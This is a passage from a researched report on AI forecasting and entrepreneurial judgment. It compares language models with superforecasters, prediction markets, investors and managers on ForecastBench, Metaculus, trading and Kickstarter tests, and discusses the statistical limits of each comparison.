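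This narrowing can reduce the range of problems a model ever solves. On the 2024 competition, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 83%. On a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A founder looking for an unusual idea might prefer the wider range if it were easy to tell which of a thousand ideas was good. A program can check them all in mathematics, but testing a single business idea may mean paying for a lease and forty bikes.

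### Training on games

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues had language models play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game. They tested the models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although this training included no mathematics problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%.

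Models that had more training beforehand gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could follow instructions, improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved by 1.4. Game training may therefore mainly teach a raw model to use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem case by case. Today's leading models have already had a lot of training in following instructions and reasoning, so these experiments probably overstate how much those models would gain from more games.

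Liu and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and about 47,000 mathematics solutions. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation, which weighs each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. An entrepreneur would need this habit most, but its lower frequency in mathematics does not mean that the model failed to carry it over, because it isn't useful for many mathematics problems.

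Later studies extend these results but use the same kind of test. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved on hard mathematics after training only on logic puzzles. According to *STRATAGEM* (2026), a reward for winning cannot separate generally useful reasoning from tricks that work in one game, so its method gives extra weight to games in which the model reasons abstractly. It reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

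The broadest comparison is in *GlyphBench*, by Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026). The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, a second on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection whose answers a program can check.

| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0% |
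| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Game training beat mathematics training by only 1.2 points, and each score comes from a single training run. When the models had to keep their answers to a quarter of the length or less, mathematics training did better. Some of the improvement over the original model may come from finishing more answers, since the original model ran out of space on 22.6% of its attempts and the game-trained model on only 6.5%. The game-trained model showed no clear change on mathematics competitions, where it scored 78.4% against 78.6% before training, or on two tests of repairing real software.

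All these tests have checkable answers, so the experiments are good evidence only that skill can spread, unevenly, from one closed-rule domain to another.

### Rewards from real events

Researchers can train a model directly on predicting some real-world events, rather than rely on skill at mathematics to carry over, because the predictions can later be checked. A question such as "Will this bill pass by June?" has a checkable answer once June is over. If the model forecasts the answer using information from before the outcome, a program can score the forecast and use the score as a reward.

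In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast using questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It trained on 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, so smaller errors received higher rewards. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before this training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices were more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

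A training method that works for mathematics made the forecasts dangerously confident. It compares several answers to one question and divides the differences in reward by their typical size, so that easy and hard questions count equally. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%. Nine times in ten the event happens, and the 100% forecast does better by 0.01. One time in ten it does not, and the 100% forecast does worse by 0.19. The honest forecast is better on average:

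$$0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

After the division, however, the small wins count as much as the large loss, so nine updates out of ten push the model towards certainty. With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 8%. The model then sometimes produced gibberish, until they added penalties for it. Methods from closed-rule domains may need changes before they work under uncertainty, but the change here was simple.

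Yes-or-no questions also don't require the model to come up with possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on 302 later questions from different news outlets. It achieved a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model fifteen times its size.

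The choice of reward affected how often the model guessed. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded it using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of the questions. A correct answer given with 5% confidence earned only about 0.1 points, so the reward gave little incentive to look for one. Adding a full point for every correct answer cut the "Unknown" responses to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. Felin and Holweg argue that systems which fit their beliefs to the data will not pursue unlikely ideas. In this experiment, changing the reward was enough to make a model propose more unlikely answers, although building an aeroplane costs far more than proposing an answer.

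The trained model's confidence also became more accurate on tests of general knowledge and science. But in a separate comparison, training only on free-form questions did not improve its answers to yes-or-no forecasting questions. A general habit such as admitting uncertainty can therefore carry over widely even when forecasting skill does not transfer from one question format to another. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested whether the gains from this kind of news-based training extend to investing real money or to tournaments against experts.

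In both experiments, someone else chose which news the model would see. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training and rewarded its final forecast. It trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions and learned to search less, from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and how often events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better. That was slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, and the market scored 0.189. Low scores were hard to achieve because Afifi and colleagues had chosen questions on which the market was undecided. The model had mostly learned to state its confidence more accurately.

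Other projects train models on tasks closer to business, or closer to real time. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a model to estimate whether the risks companies describe in filings to the US financial regulator will materialise within a set period. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day, records a model's forecasts and updates the model when the answers arrive. Because the forecasts are made before the answers are known, the answers cannot leak to the model. The project also shows that a system can keep learning as the world changes, which makes outdated training data less of a limit on performance.

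There are many such questions, but they cover only part of entrepreneurial judgment. Someone has to write each question and give it a deadline, and in Afifi and colleagues' experiment the deadlines were 7 to 90 days away. The bicycle mechanic could use such a model to estimate whether the city will ban couriers from the centre by spring. Collecting thousands of cases with known outcomes about what happens when this mechanic offers this service would be much harder, because most possible offers never reach a customer.

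### Do better chatbots trade better?

Weaker evidence comes from comparing models that already exist. If general ability carries over to decisions under uncertainty, the models that do best as chatbots should make more money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested this with 21 models over 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model received live prices and news and divided an imaginary portfolio among 15 US stocks and cash. It also managed a separate portfolio of contracts on ten Polymarket questions.

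Yu and colleagues compared the returns with scores from LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.054 for stocks. For Polymarket it was −0.38, so chatbots ranked higher on LMArena tended to do worse. Success in one market did not predict success in the other. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket, where 17 of the 21 models lost money. Yu and colleagues conclude that models built for reasoning had no advantage, though one of them, OpenAI's o3, had the second-best stock return, 6.0%.

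With only 21 models, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket. The data are evidence against a strong positive link, but they are compatible with a moderate positive link for stocks or with no link in either market. The models' results also depended on the same few weeks of news, so the 21 portfolios provide less information than 21 independent experiments would.

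Luck also makes differences in skill hard to detect. The stock portfolios' returns varied by about 10% a year, which corresponds to about 4.5 percentage points over 50 trading days, as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Much of this luck was shared, because the models could choose only from the same 15 stocks, and shared luck does not affect their ranking. But even if any two portfolios had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their returns would still typically vary by about 2 points through luck alone. A model skilful enough to earn an extra 5% a year would gain only about 1 point in 50 days, so it would take more than three years of trading to distinguish its skill from luck with reasonable confidence.

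## Forecasting tournaments: AI against the best human forecasters and against market prices

Luck affects the results of a forecasting tournament less than those of a few weeks of trading, because a tournament includes hundreds of largely unrelated questions, while the trading results depend on a handful of market movements. Tournaments also directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters still clearly beat the best AI systems. By the summer of 2026, the gap in two competitions was too small to distinguish from chance.

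### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Each round has 500 questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from public databases. One example is whether a company's share price will be higher in 30 days than it is today. A single question can have up to eight deadlines. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because much of the work is looking up past figures and calculating how often such changes occur.

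The other half, called market questions, come from Polymarket and three other platforms where people bet on events or publish probabilities. The institute considers them a better test of human-like skill because they often concern "novel, one-off events", which is close to Knight's description of uncertainty. Forecasters see the platform's price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. The price works as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, traders together put the chance at about 36%.

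Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different questions in different rounds, so their raw scores are hard to compare. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that as of early 2026 the superforecasters and the latest models on the leaderboard had no questions in common. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty.

The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced this adjustment through the project's public code and data. For a market question, the code takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market gives an event a 70% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05. Lower is better, and anyone who submits that day's market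 price scores zero.

The leaderboard then converts the result to a scale called the Brier Index. If *A* is a forecaster's average adjusted score and *D* is the market's average squared error over all the questions, the index is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{D + A}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The overall score is the plain average of the results on market and dataset questions.

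### Likely parity, with an old human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute announced its main finding in the title of a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The test of equal accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

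Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Bastani and colleagues had extrapolated from earlier progress to estimate that AI would reach overall parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. AI reached it a few months before their central estimate.

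The comparison's main weakness is the age of the human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had known outcomes, and those 57 make up half of their overall score. Every newer AI system is compared with them through the difficulty adjustment, an extrapolation that the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

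### Metaculus asks people and bots the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval tournaments, where professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them.

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The head-to-head score for such a question is

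$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 79%, the score is about −1.25. This was also the bot team's average over the 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 the average had been −20.03, as if the bots had given about 65% wherever the professionals gave 80%.

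Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a still smaller gap for the following season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

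The teams seem to have come closer on individual questions as well as on average. The 95% interval was less than half as wide in spring 2026 as in the second quarter of 2025, with almost the same number of questions.

The individual rankings for spring look much worse for the bots, because nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. But the ninth professional averaged 20.57 points per question and the top-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Metaculus also based its rankings on total points, which penalised bots that skipped questions. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the professionals but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 questions. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

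Combining forecasts helped the bots because some of their errors cancelled out. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. On 20 August a bot led the summer contest, and de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. But with so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins.

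### Will progress stop at the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if people already forecast about as well as anyone can. But AI would also match people for a time if it were steadily improving and on its way to surpassing them. The bots improved by only one point between spring and summer 2026, far too small a change to show whether progress has slowed (p = 0.784). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the question of whether AI will stop at parity as a test of whether human ability marks a limit in other fields too, and predicts a decisive answer within two years.

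Small tournaments may not provide that answer. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions to narrow the 95% interval to plus or minus one point. Over 99 questions, a bot team with a real one-point lead over the professionals would usually look tied with them. Yet a lead too small to detect in a tournament can be worth a lot to someone who can use it many times, as the betting example showed.

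The human forecasters probably have some AI help. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, notes that professional forecasters use language models too. This makes the tournaments more like the contest Barak and Edelman imagined between AI and AI-assisted people. So far AI has gained no clear advantage, at least when forecasting a few months ahead.

Even when AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they can be more practical because they cost much less. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander asked one commercial system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A second system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that these forecasts are accurate, and nobody will know for years whether they were any good. But a founder who would never pay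 a team of superforecasters to spend weeks on one question could afford to ask an AI forecaster hundreds of questions.

### How much do forecasters add to the price?

On ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster can get a respectable score just by repeating the market price. But someone who wants to profit from a forecast needs to know something the price does not already reflect. Dominus therefore calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, and called it the copier line.

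In August 2026 the market's average squared error on the due date, *D*, was 0.0769. Copying the due-date price gives an adjusted score of zero, so the Brier Index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. But forecasters see an older price, whose average squared error is about 0.0076 higher, so copying it would score 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or about 70.9.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
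|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to forecasters | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | 50.0 |

Without the market price, the institute's own test models, which don't search the news, had almost no useful information about these questions. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged.

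Dominus then tested each of 527 entries that had at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. With so many tests, a few entries will appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The test compared these 442 entries with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the forecasters' instructions. Dominus is therefore not quite accurate in describing them as worse than the price they were handed. On a more lenient comparison with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) scored no better than copying that price would have. That count includes no test for luck. The 527 entries also cover 33 rounds of forecasts, including many from older models, so the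 total is weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to beating the due-date price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to read these without the correction because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before anyone knew their scores. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard. Dominus tested many of the same results in August, so luck that helped Cassi reach the top could also have lowered its p-value.

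The analysis is pseudonymous, so its value depends on whether others can check it. Dominus published the method and used public data. The formula gives 75.58 for the superforecasters, which matches the 75.6 on the official leaderboard. The institute confirms in its own posts that it adjusts for difficulty and compares forecasters who answered different questions. Dominus also reports that the institute, when asked, confirmed why it measures difficulty by the due-date price.

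The calculation also explains an apparent decline in human performance. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported the superforecasters ahead of the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because harder questions had been added to the pool. These raised *D* by about 37%, which lowers everyone's index. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, but the rise in *D* does not explain why Cassi overtook the superforecasters, since the same *D* applies to both.

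Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found a similar difficulty in beating the market price when testing four AI systems, including Murphy's own, on past ForecastBench questions. On the market questions, which numbered at most 200, none beat the price by a statistically significant margin. Murphy's system had the largest lead, scoring 83.8 against 81.5 for the price. Its clear advantage was on dataset questions, where the simple baseline used only historical averages.

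About half of the market questions also left forecasters little to add, because the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. Questions with the kind of uncertainty that interests entrepreneurs are therefore a small part of the test, but they may be where forecasters can contribute most.

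### A worse forecast can still improve the price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI research group at Bridgewater, a hedge fund. Ten AI agents researched each question separately. A supervising agent then looked for disagreements among them and searched for facts that might settle them. Finally, the system moved the combined probability further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

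On past ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from prediction markets in politics, economics and technology with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The market price beat the AI on this test, 0.111 to 0.126. But a mixture that gave about two thirds of the weight to the market and one third to the AI scored 0.106, better than either alone.

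A less accurate forecaster can help in this way if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 70% and 90%, and the AI gave them 90% and 60%. The market's average squared error is 0.05 and the AI's is 0.085. A weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the market gives about 77% and 80%, with an average squared error of 0.047. This is lower than the market's error because the AI gave the first event a higher probability.

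The result is encouraging for AI judgment because it suggests that the system found information that traders had missed or underweighted. However, the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each at five different dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The outcomes were also already known when the system was tested, so its searches could have turned up information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results did, although removing every suspicious response barely changed the system's ForecastBench score.

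They also ran a small prospective test in August 2025, in which they blocked the system from looking up prices on the main prediction markets. On 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without any search, the same system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Fagan's account of learning systems fits the version without search, whose knowledge was out of date. Looking up the news fixed most of that problem without any retraining.

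How well an AI forecaster does against market prices depends heavily on the market. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the AIA Forecaster beat the price by 0.075 to 0.097, and mixing in the price did not improve its forecasts. Some of those prices came from platforms where people stake little or no real money, so fewer skilled traders had a reason to correct them. Founders more often face prices like these, or have none to consult. The bicycle mechanic has no market price for how likely couriers are to rent, so an AI forecast could be useful there even if it would be less accurate than the prices in a busy market.

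### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest public criticism of the parity finding comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in their reputation. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), Good Judgment objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024. Those forecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites experiments in which teams beat individuals.

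The institute concedes the point about age. The point about working alone is only partly right, because the benchmark uses the median of several superforecasters' answers, which cancels some individual errors. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the AI. This complaint does not apply to Cassi, which combines several models. But the ForecastBench comparison does not include superforecasters arguing with one another over several weeks, which is how Good Judgment says they work best.

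Good Judgment also doubts that the top systems forecast independently. An earlier test had found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prices it was given. Cassi uses prices openly. If its forecast differs greatly from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues reported that this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some cited them in their written reasons. Access to prices therefore does not explain how Cassi matched them, though it makes both look better than they would on questions without a market.

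Good Judgment supported its case by noting that Metaculus's professionals had won every tournament "by a large margin". The spring and summer results have since made this argument outdated.

Good Judgment's other main evidence is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts for US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By the company's account, the newspaper compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters, and took steps to keep later information from the AI. The AI did as well as the market but no better. According to its explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet recognise where the market was wrong.

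Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these Federal Reserve decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct call can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 92%. It would be better on average only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%. The whole test covers fewer than twenty decisions, because the Federal Reserve holds about eight scheduled meetings a year.

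Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices cannot resist a market's overreaction to news. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders suddenly stopped expecting further rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This is a fair criticism of systems that follow prices, but it does not apply to AI in general, since the AIA Forecaster did well in its live test without access to prediction-market prices.

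### Questions with a plan inside them

Forecasting tournaments test predictions of what will happen, but a founder usually needs to predict what will happen if the company does something. Alexander (2026) discusses this gap in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* after talking with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another occurs. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

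An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead someone making a decision. Suppose the mechanic asks how many bikes will be out on hire in June if the rental price falls in May. The mechanic would probably cut the price only if business was already bad, so an accurate forecast might be low even though the cut would bring in customers. To choose a price, the mechanic needs to know how much the cut itself would change demand.

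Causal forecasts are hard to score because when a company changes its price, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. The institute is therefore experimenting with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see that decision's effect. The ability to restart games also made AlphaZero's training possible, but it is uncertain whether skill in a game carries over to real customers.

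The results also don't show how well people or AI forecast years ahead. The spring Metaculus questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and the ForecastBench questions in Murphy's study had outcomes within about 90 days. A founder who signs a five-year lease has to look further ahead. Forecasters also have a poor record in at least one fast-changing field. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that both people and machines relied too much on the past.

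In all these tests, someone else chooses the questions. Metaculus staff write theirs, a program fills in ForecastBench's templates, and Good Judgment collects topics from decision-makers. Each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. An AI forecaster could estimate within minutes whether forty couriers will rent bikes by June, but only after someone has thought of renting bikes to couriers. Language models can also write questions, as they did for Chandak and colleagues, but these tournaments don't score forecasters on their ability to find questions worth asking.

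## Predicting which ventures succeed and advising founders

Like forecasters in a tournament, investors mostly answer questions that other people bring them. They estimate which of the ventures founders present are worth funding. Researchers have tested AI on this task using crowdfunding campaigns, which produce results within weeks, and start-ups, which take years. Other researchers have given AI advisers to people who already run businesses and measured the effect on profits.

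### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

AI beat people most clearly in the Kickstarter tournament that Csaszar and colleagues ran in late 2025. They gave 19 language models anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long, of 30 live projects. The summaries covered the product, the team and the risks, but not the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, in case it favoured whichever it read first, for a total of 870 comparisons. In each comparison, it wrote a short analysis and named the project it expected to raise more. Each model's final ranking ordered the projects by how often it had picked them.

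The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors. Each manager judged only three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined all the managers' choices into one ranking. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and banking. Each investor ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without using AI or a search engine.

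When the campaigns closed, the researchers compared each ranking with the money raised, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual position, and *n* is the number of projects. Suppose four projects finish in the order A, B, C, D and someone predicted B, A, C, D. A and B are each one place off, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

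The share of correctly ordered pairs is easier to picture. In the example, the forecaster got five of the six pairs right, or 83%. No exact formula turns ρ into this share, because ρ penalises large misplacements more heavily. The researchers therefore counted the pairs, leaving out ties, and calculated

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{share right} = \frac{\gamma + 1}{2}$$

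| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The average model scored 0.51, also above the best investor. (The best human got roughly 60% of pairs right according to the paper's introduction but 67% according to its results, so the introduction makes the gap look wider.) Gemini's lead over the managers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Three recent MBA students are also a poor substitute for the best human judges of crowdfunding. The tournament shows that good models beat competent people with general business experience, but it doesn't show superhuman skill.

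A simple rule, ranking every physical product above all the software, would have beaten those people too. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. With each group ordered at random, the rule would on average have ordered 69% of the pairs correctly, with a rank correlation of about 0.54. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but this one also works on a second set of 26 projects that Csaszar and colleagues used to retest the models. There it orders about 67% of pairs correctly, and its correlation is about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a version of GPT-5 and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

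Kickstarter's backers evidently prefer gadgets to apps, and a model trained on text about thousands of past campaigns may have learned this. So part of the AI advantage could come from familiarity with a lasting pattern on one website that an experienced Kickstarter backer would also recognize. The best models still did clearly better than the rule, so they must have used other predictive information in the summaries.

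The ranking of all 30 projects also matters less to an investor than finding the few big winners. Csaszar and colleagues therefore added up the money raised by each forecaster's five favourites and divided it by the total for the five projects that raised the most. The managers' combined ranking captured 85%, about as much as many of the leading models, while the best investor captured only 50%. But two projects, a vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, accounted for 78% of the money raised by the actual top five. A forecaster's score therefore depends mostly on whether those two were among its favourites, which makes it weak evidence of how well anyone picks winners.

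### Which models forecast best?

Csaszar and colleagues also checked whether models with higher scores on three general tests were more accurate: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). When each test was analyzed separately, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rank correlation 0.084 higher for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.045 higher for LiveCodeBench and 0.029 higher for MMLU-Pro. Only the figure for Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant, and it rose to 0.154 when the regression included all three tests.

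The regression mildly supports transfer from general ability to judging ventures, but it doesn't establish which ability transfers. The researchers conclude that foresight depends more on reasoning across fields than on recalling facts or following procedures, but 19 models are too few to support that. The uncertainty around the programming figure runs from about −0.03 to 0.12, so programming skill could matter as much as the expert exam. Anthropic's Claude models were an odd exception, ranking near the bottom despite strong scores on the general tests, as was the smallest of three Gemma models, which beat the largest.

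An equal mixture of Gemini's ranking and the best investor's had a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. In forecasting research by Bridgewater's AI group, adding a less accurate AI's forecasts to the market price did improve accuracy, but that mixture gave the market price about twice as much weight as the AI. Giving the investor less weight might have helped here too.

In an experiment reported in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated start-ups. Using a language model changed how they thought about the ventures but did not significantly improve their predictions.

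### Raising money is not surviving

Kleinert et al. tested whether AI models could predict fundraising and survival from 171 past pitches by new ventures. The models' evaluations matched the amount of money raised quite well. The models also seemed able to predict which firms would survive, but this accuracy largely reflected training data that already included information about some of the firms. Accurate predictions of fundraising are therefore poor evidence that a model can predict survival.

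Start-up investors wait much longer to learn whether a company succeeded, so researchers rely on old cases and try to hide the founders' identities. For *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) collected the career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, and removed names, employers, places and dates. They counted a founder as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above that. About 1.9% of such start-ups meet this standard, but Chen and colleagues raised the share to 9% in their data to have enough successes to measure.

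With successes this rare, a model could be right 91% of the time by rejecting everyone. The researchers instead measured precision, the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall, the share of all successful founders that it picked. They combined them in a score that gives precision more weight, since a bad investment costs more than a missed one:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

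| Model | Combined score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 20.9% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.2% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 59.1% | 3.0% |

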